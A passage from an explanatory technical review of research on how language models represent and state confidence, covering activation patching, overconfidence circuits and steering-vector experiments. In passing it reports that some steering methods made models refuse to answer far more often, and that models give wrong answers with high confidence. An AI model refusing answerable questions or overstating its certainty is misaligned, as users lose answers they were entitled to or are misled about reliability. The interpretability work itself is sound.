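So the newline's natural activation carries usable information about confidence, but restoring it recovered only a quarter of what the corruption had removed. Kumaran and colleagues expected a partial recovery because the corrupted answer still affected every other position. The recovery could also be partial because much of the information normally takes other paths through the model.

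To test whether Gemma needs the information at the newline or only keeps a spare copy there, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted Gemma's ratings, again most strongly around layer 25. Doing the same to the next token had no effect.

In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching the newline also restored confidence, but ablating it made no difference. Probes could read Magistral's confidence about as well from the end of its written reasoning as from the newline, so the information could probably reach the colon without passing through the newline.

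Interventions can also mislead by pushing a model into states it never normally reaches. Kumaran and colleagues compared altered activations with the natural variation between trials and report that the alterations stayed within it. At the stronger steering setting, however, the altered vectors had cosines of 0.992 to 0.995 with the originals, slightly below the range that covers 90% of natural pairs (0.997 or 0.998 to 1). Still, equally large shifts at the next token did not change confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect on confidence.

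### Moving a state between questions

The newline might store only the answer's content, not confidence itself. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline activations between confident and doubtful trials, leaving each trial's question and answer unchanged.

When the researchers swapped internal states between trials, Gemma's confidence moved towards that of the donor trial, most strongly in layer 26. Any swap causes some disruption, so they also swapped states between trials of similar confidence and looked for effects beyond that baseline. They matched donors and recipients on question and answer length. The swap changes the confidence while the answer stays fixed, which many interventions fail to do.

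This is the paper's best evidence that the newline holds something specific to confidence, but it can't show whether that is an evaluation of the answer or another property that confident trials share. If Gemma tends to be confident about famous subjects, for example, a state that represented fame would also carry high confidence from one question to another.

### Blocking the routes

In the remaining experiments, Kumaran and colleagues set the attention from one position to another to zero and counted how often the first token of the rating changed. As a control, they blocked the colon's attention to the token after the newline, which changed about 10% of ratings.

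| Prompt | Blocked attention | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Long | From the colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
| Long | From the colon to the newline | No more than the control |
| Long | From all later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| Long | From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but the newline can still attend to it | 20% |
| Long | From all later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
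| Long | The same, but the newline can still attend to it | 40% |
| Short | From the colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
| Short | From the colon to the newline | About 21% |
| Short | From the newline to the answer | About 20% |

Ratings evidently don't depend on the colon attending directly to the question and answer, which rules out the simplest form of the just-in-time hypothesis. But with the long prompt, they didn't depend on the colon attending to the newline either, although cached retrieval suggests they should. Kumaran and colleagues think the information passed through the many instruction tokens in between, so they wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With that prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the newline did change ratings, and the effect peaked in layers 30 to 36. The effect of blocking attention from the newline to the answer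 peaked earlier, in layers 22 to 28. Cached retrieval predicts this order, although the effect was only about 11 percentage points above the control.

The long prompt allows another explanation. Positions late in the instructions hold information about both the request and the answer, so the model could evaluate the answer there and pass the result to the colon. It would still be computing its confidence on request, but before the colon. With the long prompt, the newline can relay much of the information the rating depends on, because letting only the newline attend to the last answer token reduced the share of changed ratings from 50% to 20%. But the model can usually give the same rating without the newline, since blocking every later token from attending to it left 80% of ratings unchanged.

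Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway, though not the only one. That seems fair for the short prompt. For the long prompt, it is safer to conclude only that a stored evaluation influences the rating, and how much it contributes is uncertain. Nobody has yet identified the attention heads that retrieve this evaluation.

### What the stored state contains

If verbal confidence simply repeated the probabilities that produced the answer, those probabilities should predict it well. They don't. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a regression to six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum, and together these explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Adding the newline's activations explained a further 38%:

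$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{token probabilities}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

For comparison, the ratings Gemma gave when it first answered the questions explained 40% of the variation in its later ratings. The stored state therefore contains a good deal of information about confidence that is not in the token probabilities.

The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well above the layers where interventions at the newline had their largest effects, so some of what the regression read there may come too late to affect the stated confidence. The figure also depends on how one fits the regression. Another analysis in the paper used a different penalty on large weights and explained about 75% of the variation from the newline alone. Probes could also read confidence at the next token, where none of the interventions had any effect.

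Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the last position before the answer, whose vector produces the logits for the answer's first token. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the signal that chose the answer, so changing this vector should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation there did not change the rating. They conclude that Gemma makes a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The test is incomplete because the probabilities of the answer's later tokens come from positions inside the answer.

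The position before the answer looks more informative in multiple-choice tests. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues found that activations at that position explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in verbal confidence than token-probability confidence did. Activations before the options appeared explained almost none of it. A model given the options can presumably start comparing them before it chooses, while on an open question it has to produce a candidate first. These results come from probes, so they do not show that the model uses this information when it states its confidence.

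The case for an "evaluation of fit" rests largely on ruling out other explanations. Token probabilities explain little of the stored state, and the answer's content alone can't explain the swaps, but the state could still reflect several things other than a judgement about quality. In later work, Kumaran found that the state after the answer reflects the model's readiness to commit more than its correctness. Although the stated confidence carries more information than token probabilities, it was less accurate at separating Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for average token probability.

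The main findings held when Kumaran and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, when they used mathematics problems or MMLU, and when they repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 7B, though steering had a weaker effect on that model. They didn't test paraphrases of the request or instructions to sound more or less certain.

### Measuring the pull towards high numbers

Zhao and colleagues began with wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of factual questions: PopQA, which covers subjects from obscure to famous; NQOpen, which comes from Google searches; and MMLU. Each model answered a question and then, in a second step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

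To trace a number back through a network, they needed a quantity that changes smoothly as the activations change, and a printed "85" doesn't. They used the gap between the logits for high and low numbers at the point where the model is about to state its confidence:

$$G = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal H} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal L} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$, $\mathcal H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal L$ contains six from 0 to 30. Llama's average gap on the PopQA cases selected for the circuit tests was 4.79. Since softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, a typical high number was about $e^{4.79}$, or 120, times as probable as a typical low one. Subtracting the low numbers' logits helps avoid mistaking an intervention that weakens all the logits for one that lowers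 the stated confidence.

The gap is a reasonable stand-in for stated confidence. When the researchers changed the answer in the prompt, changes in the gap correlated with changes in the stated confidence (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

### Putting in the true answer

To find the components that produce a high score, researchers need a comparison case with a lower score. For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues copied the conversation and changed only the model's earlier message, so that it contained the true answer. In the Babbage example, "London" would replace "Cambridge", and the model would then output a confidence score for "London".

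The model's confidence in its wrong answer could rise, fall or stay about the same when the conversation contained the right one. Zhao and colleagues searched for their circuit only in cases where it fell sharply. They excluded the other cases because opposite effects would cancel out in an average. This is sensible if the aim is to isolate a strong signal, but it selects questions on which the model had been confident in a wrong answer. A circuit from those questions can't show how confidence usually relates to correctness.

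A further control tested whether the new answer had to be true to lower confidence. A plausible wrong answer lowered it about as much as the true one. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit responds to which answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

That conclusion is right about correctness, but the model could still be evaluating how well an answer fits the question. If it strongly associates Babbage with Cambridge, both London and Bristol may seem to fit worse, and a genuine but mistaken evaluation would lower confidence in both. The chat format alone can't explain the drop. Every version put the answer in the assistant's message, so the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found should apply equally to all of them.

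### From half a million edges to three thousand

Zhao and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that produced the difference between the two conversations. In the graph they used, an edge connects one component to a later component that reads its output from the residual stream. Qwen has 527,743 edges and Llama has 693,267, so patching each one separately would require hundreds of thousands of runs for every question.

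Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once using gradients. A gradient measures how much the gap would change for a small change in the receiving component's input. For each edge, the method multiplies this gradient by the difference in the sending component's output between the two conversations. If that output differs by 0.2 in some direction, and the gap rises by 3 per unit of change in the receiving component's input in that direction, the edge gets a score of 0.6.

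A slope measured at one point can mislead when the response levels off. A component might have a large effect overall but sit on a flat part of its curve, where its gradient is near zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over five points between the two conversations:

$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{own}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{true}}\bigr)\cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\partial G}{\partial\, \text{input}_b}\bigg|_{x_k}$$

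The superscripts distinguish the conversation containing the model's own answer from the one containing the true answer, and the $x_k$ are the intermediate points. These scores are estimates, so the researchers had to test the resulting circuit by intervening on it.

The circuit consists of the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, less than 0.6% of the total. Keeping only about the top 2,000 to 3,000 edges active reproduced more than 70% of the difference in the gap between the two conversations, and with more edges this share levelled off above 85%. Removing the 3,000 edges from the full model eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap in the four reported combinations of model and dataset (PopQA and NQOpen). For Llama on PopQA, the gap fell from 4.79 to 1.23. A typical high number was then still about 3.4 times as probable as a low one, so the circuit accounts for most, but not all, of the preference for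 high confidence.

Most of the important components are in the middle and upper layers. In Qwen they are nearly all MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. Llama's include several MLP blocks and two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 of 28. Eight of Qwen's ten highest-scoring components on PopQA also ranked in the top ten on both other datasets, as did seven of Llama's.

Zhao and colleagues then ablated the top ten components at the final position, where the model is about to state its confidence. Several early MLP blocks in Llama, which the researchers describe as relays, had no effect when ablated alone. Those blocks might still matter at earlier positions, such as the answer, where they were not ablated. In Qwen on PopQA, ablating all ten components together reduced the gap by 8.5, much less than the sum of their separate effects (about 20.3), so their contributions overlap heavily.

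The circuit was fairly stable under changes to the method. Six to eight of Qwen's top ten components stayed in the top ten under three rewordings of the confidence request, and at least nine did under different choices of high and low numbers. A larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, also relied mainly on MLP blocks in its later layers, and the same nine blocks ranked in the top ten on both PopQA and NQOpen.

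Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen's choice of answer, and only three of the top ten components matched those for confidence. This seems to conflict with the evidence from Teplica and colleagues that answers and uncertainty share components, but that evidence came from tracing a probe rather than a stated number. Zhao and colleagues also used only questions that the model had answered wrongly for this comparison.

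The researchers also looked at the excluded cases in which the true answer raised confidence. None of the top ten components in those cases were in the overconfidence circuit, and more of them were attention heads. So the model's confidence does respond to the truth on some questions, apparently through different components. If a single evaluation governed both kinds of case, the same components should appear in both, pushing in opposite directions. The lack of overlap is evidence against that, provided the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, because a signed ranking would put the same component at the top of one list and the bottom of the other.

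### Recalibrating the score

If the circuit inflates confidence, weakening it should make the scores more realistic. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the top ten components, at the final position and only while the model was stating its confidence. One method replaced each component's output with an average from conversations containing the true answer. The other subtracted $\alpha$ times the average difference between the two conversations, where $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole average difference.

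Both methods used examples from the selected cases but applied the same change to every question in the dataset. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA.

| Intervention | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, α = 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Replacement with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

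ECE fell by as much as 97%, but the best ECE and the best Brier score came from different settings. Changing the setting from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy was the same at both settings because the answers were fixed before steering began. Since calibration improved, the worse Brier score must come from lower resolution, meaning that the scores were worse at distinguishing between answers with different chances of being right.

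After steering, the scores may have almost entirely stopped distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. If a model's accuracy is 20%, a constant score equal to that accuracy has a Brier score of 0.16. Several of the figures suggest that Llama's accuracy was close to 20%. A constant score 57 points above that accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.485, near the 0.495 that Llama obtained before steering. Strong steering brought the Brier score to about 0.16, where it stayed. Replacing components with averages, which removes most of what they contribute about the individual question, produced the same value.

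This is an inference from the summary scores. If Llama's accuracy were 25%, a constant confidence would score 0.19, and the steered confidence would still contain useful information. Reliability curves, which plot accuracy against confidence, moved much closer to the ideal diagonal under both interventions. But a curve can lie close to the diagonal even when nearly all the answers fall into one bin, because it doesn't show how many answers each point represents. Either a histogram of the steered confidence scores or their AUROC would settle whether they still contain useful information.

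Steering at 0.5 is more useful for telling good answers from bad ones, but its Brier score of 0.146 is only about 9% below that of the constant, again assuming 20% accuracy. On MMLU we can make a comparison without knowing the accuracy, because giving every answer 50% confidence always results in a Brier score of 0.25. Qwen's best steered score was worse, at 0.263, and Llama's was slightly better, at 0.242.

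In each of the four combinations compared, at least one simpler method calibrated the numbers better than the interventions did. For example, Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy using labelled answers, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to outperform these methods, and present the recalibration partly as further causal evidence for the circuit. The recalibration does show that these components affect how high the numbers are. But if a model is 57 points too confident, almost any change that lowers all its scores will improve its ECE, so the improvement can't show that the circuit represents overconfidence specifically.

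### An evaluation or a habit

According to Kumaran and colleagues, a model's stated confidence reports an evaluation of its answer. Zhao and colleagues describe a core that produces high confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct, and suggest that it may impose a default towards high numbers. If so, it would often be a mistake to explain a score of 80% by the model's evaluation of the answer, because the default would account for much of the score.

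Model size may account for some of the disagreement. A model with 27 billion parameters may evaluate its answers better than one with 3 billion, and nobody has run the overconfidence analysis on Gemma 3 27B. But size isn't the whole explanation, because both groups also studied the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. Its confidence had an ECE of 0.06 when Kumaran and colleagues asked it to rate trivia answers with a phrase, and 0.647 when Zhao and colleagues asked for a number on PopQA. The two studies used different questions and confidence scales. They also placed the answer differently. Kumaran and colleagues quoted it inside the request, while Zhao and colleagues left it in the assistant's message, where ownership bias could raise the confidence score.

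The cases differed even more. Gemma got 77% of its trivia questions right, and the steering vectors came only from correct answers, while the overconfidence circuit came only from wrong answers to which the model gave far too much confidence. A model could evaluate fit quite well overall and still have a circuit like this on the questions where its evaluation fails.

Zhao and colleagues tested and steered their components at the final position, which corresponds to the colon in Gemma, while the main finding of Kumaran and colleagues concerns the newline, which comes earlier in the text. The overconfidence circuit may therefore be the last stage of a process that begins with a stored evaluation. In Llama, the two important attention heads are halfway up the network, about as high as the layers in which Gemma's colon draws on the newline. These heads could retrieve the evaluation, but nobody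 has checked where they attend when the model states its confidence.

If the circuit's components turn any evaluation into a number, they should be active on every set of questions, so the circuit's stability across datasets is weak evidence for a default towards high numbers. Miao and Ungar found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence, but that doesn't establish such a default either, because an evaluation of fit can differ from actual accuracy.

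The recalibration results suggest that the components do more than add the same amount of confidence to every answer. If that were all they did, removing them would not change how the answers rank. But on PopQA, replacing Llama's ten components with averages seems to have left scores that barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The components may have carried information about individual answers. The printed scale may also explain the result, if the intervention pushed nearly every answer to the same low number.

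An experiment on Qwen2.5 7B could distinguish these possibilities by testing several answers to every question, each in the same place in the conversation. For Babbage's birthplace, the answers might be Cambridge, London, Bristol and Tokyo. The experiment would measure how much the overconfidence circuit adds to the logit gap for each answer. If the circuit carries an evaluation of fit, its contribution should be highest for the answer the model finds most plausible, even if that is Cambridge, and lowest for Tokyo. If it writes a default, its contribution should be about the same for all four.

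They could then move the newline's activation from the Tokyo conversation into the Cambridge one. If the circuit's contribution fell, that would show that the circuit uses the stored evaluation. Finally, they could remove the circuit and compute AUROC from the logit gap, which has no minimum where scores pile up. AUROC should stay the same if the circuit supplies a default, but move closer to 0.5 if it carries an evaluation.

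## What steering experiments show about confidence

Several experiments used steering to change a model's stated confidence. Steering takes little compute and often works, but it is harder to know what a successful test implies about a score the model gave without steering.

### Making and applying a steering vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, follow a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. It starts with questions $x_i$, each paired with an answer that shows the desired behaviour ($y_i^+$) and one that doesn't ($y_i^-$). For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, and the answers "Yes" and "No". The researcher runs the model on both versions, records the residual stream at the answer token in one layer, and averages the differences:

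$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\bigr]$$

Averaging across the pairs should cancel whatever is specific to one question and keep the differences the pairs share, including unintended ones. If option A were always the honest answer, the vector would partly represent the letter A, so Tan and colleagues randomised the letters. Confidence vectors often lack this kind of control because they usually come from confident and doubtful cases on different questions, which may also differ in topic or difficulty.

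To steer, the researcher adds $\lambda v$ to the same layer while the model runs. Tan and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other answer. They define "steerability" as the slope of the line that best fits this difference against $\lambda$. With a slope of 0.8, raising $\lambda$ by one multiplies the odds of the desired answer relative to the other by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2.

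### Steering towards the truth

An influential early attempt aimed at the answers themselves. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA 7B to separate true answers from false ones, and the best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model wrote each token, shifted each head's output $x$:

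$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

"I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer on this test, so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Truthful (%) | Truthful × informative (%) |
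|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Dividing the second score by the first shows that Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, while Alpaca's hardly fell.

These gains are large, and steering along a random direction produced almost none. But they don't show that the model normally uses these directions to decide what is true. The chosen strength was 15 standard deviations, far outside the normal range of activations. LLaMA's accuracy at ranking a true answer above false ones barely changed, from 25.7% to 25.9%, so the intervention may have changed the kind of answer the model wrote more than its preference among given answers. In a separate comparison, steering along the probe's own direction raised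 the combined score from 30.5% to 34.8%, while using the difference of averages raised it to 42.3%, so the best direction for reading truth was not the best for steering.

Later work has confirmed that this kind of steering can work but has also found drawbacks. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that inference-time intervention made Llama 2 7B more truthful partly by making it refuse, with refusals reaching 31% of all answers. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticizes the method for steering every answer with the same strength, which may spoil correct ones. Newer methods do better. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised Llama 3 8B's combined score by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of answers informative. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three methods raised the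 honesty of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2% on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

Steering can have side effects that show up only in cases the main test doesn't cover. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but their accuracy fell significantly when the supplied text was a distraction.

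### A direction for hedging

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) steered how much doubt a model expresses in its answers. They define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored the answers.

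Ji and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of the questions that drew the most uncertain answers, subtracted the same average for the questions that drew the most certain answers, and scaled the resulting vector to length one. Adding this vector made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters hedge more on three sets of factual questions, and subtracting it made them hedge less. Vectors made from different sets of questions pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onwards, and a vector made from one set also changed how much the models hedged on the other two.

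The experiments by Ji and colleagues show that steering along one direction is enough to change verbal uncertainty. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that a single linear feature governs it, because the model may have other ways to produce a hedge. The vector comes from activations at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer, so it can't represent a judgement of a finished answer. It may partly represent how obscure the question is, since obscure questions tend to draw hedges.

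Before steering, hedging followed the model's actual inconsistency only loosely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third. Ji and colleagues therefore chose the steering strength for each question from the gap between the two:

$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\bigl(\text{semantic}(x) - \text{verbal}(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

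If the rescaled semantic entropy is 0.8 and verbal uncertainty is 0.1, the steering strength is 0.7, or the maximum strength if that is lower. If verbal uncertainty already exceeds the rescaled entropy, the strength is zero, so the method can increase hedging but not reduce it.

The method cut confident wrong answers by about 30% on average. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the three sets. Before steering, nearly every wrong answer was confident.

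| Model | Confident and wrong | Hedged but wrong, after | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

In the smaller Llama model, about two-thirds of the improvement came from refusals and a third from hedged answers. Qwen showed the reverse pattern. The share of correct answers fell by at most 2.1 points. That is a reasonable trade for many uses, though it moves the model towards the same refusals that were a problem with inference-time intervention.

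A control experiment by Ji and colleagues suggests that the steering vector's direction explains only part of its effect. They replaced the vector with random ones of the same strength, applied to the same questions. On one question set, TriviaQA, confident errors in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the real one, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from disturbing the model at the right moments, in any direction. On the other two sets, random vectors achieved 36% and 40% of the benefit, so the direction mattered more. The researchers used semantic entropy to decide when to steer, so, as in Miao and Ungar's adaptive steering, the good estimate of uncertainty came from outside the signal they steered.

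### Twenty features for uncertainty

If one direction controlled all expressions of doubt, steering it should change hedges, refusals and numerical ratings together. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tests all three in Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

The experiment used 450 short stories in which the evidence determines how certain the model should be. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil *is* in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil *might* be in the blue box. The model had to complete a sentence about the object, answer with "I don't know" as an option, or rate its confidence from 1 to 5, with anything below 5 counted as uncertain. On stories that left the answer open, the model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when completing a sentence,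 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when rating its confidence.

The researchers looked for the cause using transcoders, which are trained replacements for MLP blocks that rebuild a block's output from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers searched layers 20 to 29, using only stories that the model had completed correctly. They kept features that were more active in one kind of story than in the other, then estimated how strongly each of the top 500 pushed the next token towards "is" or "did" and away from "might" or "could". They ranked features highly if they scored well on both measures, and excluded any that were active in one kind of story but pushed towards the words that suit the other.

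Mazzaccara and colleagues found that a small group of specialised features supplied most of the push towards "might" and "could", while the push towards "is" came from a broad set of features active in both kinds of story. They describe certainty as the model's default and uncertainty as an override. In the stories where the model wrongly wrote "is" or "did", only 43.5% of the uncertainty features were active, and those were weaker than usual.

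To test this, they multiplied the activations of the top 20 uncertainty features on the stories that the model had got wrong.

| Format | Overconfident errors | Boost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" against "might" | 34 | 1.5× | 23 |
| "is" against "might" | 34 | 2.5× and above | 32 |
| Option of "I don't know" | 82 | 3× | 30 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 3× | 1 |

Suppressing the same 20 features had the opposite effect on stories the model had completed correctly. The share of suitably uncertain answers fell from 99% to 39% when the researchers halved the features' activations, and to zero when they removed the features. Removing 20 random features had no effect, and neither did removing the top 20 certainty features from stories with a certain answer. This is strong evidence that the model needs the uncertainty features to write "might" in these stories.

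Boosting them produces "might", which is less surprising because the researchers selected them partly for pushing towards that word. The change from committed answers to "I don't know" is a better test because it involves different words. The boost also raised accuracy on translated stories, from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian and from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese. These tests applied the boost only where the model had answered wrongly, so they can't show whether it would add false doubt to stories with a certain answer. In a further test on everyday events, the boost made answers about improbable events progressively less certain but left "very certain" answers about probable ones unchanged, which offers some reassurance.

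### Why the number did not move

The same boost hardly changed the ratings. Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to saturation. The model gave the token "5" an average probability of 0.95 on these errors, and the boost lowered the expected rating slightly but couldn't make another number the most likely.

Saturation may not be the whole explanation. In the sentence format, boosting raised the average probability of an uncertain word from 0.11 to 0.95, a change of about 5 in log-odds. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of about 2.9, so a drop of 2.9 would bring a "5" at that probability down to even odds. An equally strong effect on the ratings would therefore have lowered most of them. This comparison uses averages, which can hide cases where the model was much closer to 100%, but it suggests that the features influence the number less than the words.

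The request for a rating also differs from the other two because the model had to give the number before giving any answer. A 5 could then mean certainty that the pencil is in the blue box, or certainty that the story doesn't settle where the pencil is. If it meant the second, we would not expect strengthening the model's sense that the answer was open to lower the number.

On either account, "might", "I don't know" and a rating of "5" do not all measure the same thing. In this model, the features that explain why an answer lacks "might" explain almost nothing about why its rating is inflated. In other models, steering does change numerical ratings when the intervention is derived from such ratings, as with Miao and Ungar's vectors and Zhao and colleagues' overconfidence circuit. To explain why a model said 80%, a researcher therefore needs to intervene on the computation that produces the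 number and can't rely on a direction that controls hedging. The evidence for this separation comes from one small model and one set of stories, so how far it extends is unknown.

### Many vectors, one effect

Even a vector that does move the number leaves open which internal direction deserves the credit. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no test of the model's outputs can settle this. Their argument starts from the effect of a small push. If $h$ is the activation and $o$ is the output, then

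$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each output changes per unit of change in each number in $h$. Now take any vector $u$ for which $Ju = 0$. Then

$$J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + u$ have the same effect, and no measurement of the output can tell them apart.

Suppose an activation contains only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the logit gap between high and low confidence is

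$$G = 2a + b$$

Here $J$ is the row $(2, 1)$. The vector $v = (1, 0)$ raises $G$ by 2, and the vector $u = (-1, 2)$ leaves it unchanged, because $-2 + 2 = 0$. Their sum, $v + u = (0, 2)$, therefore also raises $G$ by 2. So $v$ and $v + u$ have the same effect on confidence, even though they are at right angles, with $v$ changing only $a$ and $v + u$ changing only $b$. If $a$ measured how well the answer fits the question and $b$ measured how famous the subject is, successful steering tests could lead one researcher to conclude that confidence reflects fit and another to conclude that it reflects fame.

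Real models have far more directions with no first-order effect on the measured output. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream at each position. If an experimenter measures one logit gap on 100 prompts, a vector $u$ has to satisfy only 100 equations to have no first-order effect on any of them, and at least 3,996 independent directions do. Venkatesh and Kurapath make the stronger claim that such directions exist even when the experimenter observes every logit. This is less certain, because they rely on evidence that the Jacobian has a low effective rank, which means that many directions have little effect but may still have some.

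The argument also holds only for small pushes, since $J$ describes only the slope at the starting point. Suppose the gap in the example were $2a + b + 0.5b^2$, starting from $a = b = 0$. At a strength of 0.1, the two vectors raise it by 0.20 and 0.22, a difference an experimenter could easily miss. At full strength, they raise it by 2 and 4. Larger pushes can separate vectors that look the same at first, but they may also put the model in states it never normally reaches.

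### What the perturbation tests found

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They made vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 contrasting pairs of prompts for each. They then added random perpendicular directions to each vector and used automatic classifiers to score the models' text. With ten random directions per trait, the scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a non-negligible change.

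They also compared each vector with one from a different method, which takes the direction in which the activations vary most. The two vectors were often nearly at right angles and in one case pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet the classifier scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores would also be this close if neither vector moved them much.

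Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of the logits are evidence against the idea that these random directions do nothing. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the logits by a distance of 113. Adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them a further 118, about as much as the steering itself. They stress that this is only 0.71 times the distance of 166 between steering with $v$ and steering with a random vector instead. But replacing $v$ with a random vector removes one shift and adds another. If the two shifts are unrelated, Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance of $\sqrt{113^2 + 118^2}$, or about 163, so an ordinary random direction would produce a ratio near 0.71.

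In one of their own tests, adding a perpendicular direction also made a large difference, changing truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts like those used to make the vectors. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

The experiments show that very different interventions can get similar scores on the trait being measured, though not that the altered vectors are equivalent inside the model. This undermines the inference from "this vector raises confidence" to "this vector is the model's confidence". Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same thing without setting out to in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used seven kinds of prompt to make vectors from the same samples, and the vectors worked about equally well even though their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

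Other evidence can narrow the choice. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest structural constraints, such as requiring the model's internal variables to be sparse, independent or stable across settings, but they didn't test whether these constraints recover a unique direction. The transcoder features are an example of the sparse approach. They come with evidence about when each feature is naturally active, but any errors in the transcoder also affect the features. In the two-number example, if $a$ naturally differs between confident and doubtful answers while $b$ stays the same, only $a$ can explain the difference. Experimenters can check this with activation patching, as Kumaran and colleagues did at the newline in Gemma. Measuring more outputs also helps, because two vectors that raise confidence equally may have different effects on the answer.

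### Inputs that move the wrong way

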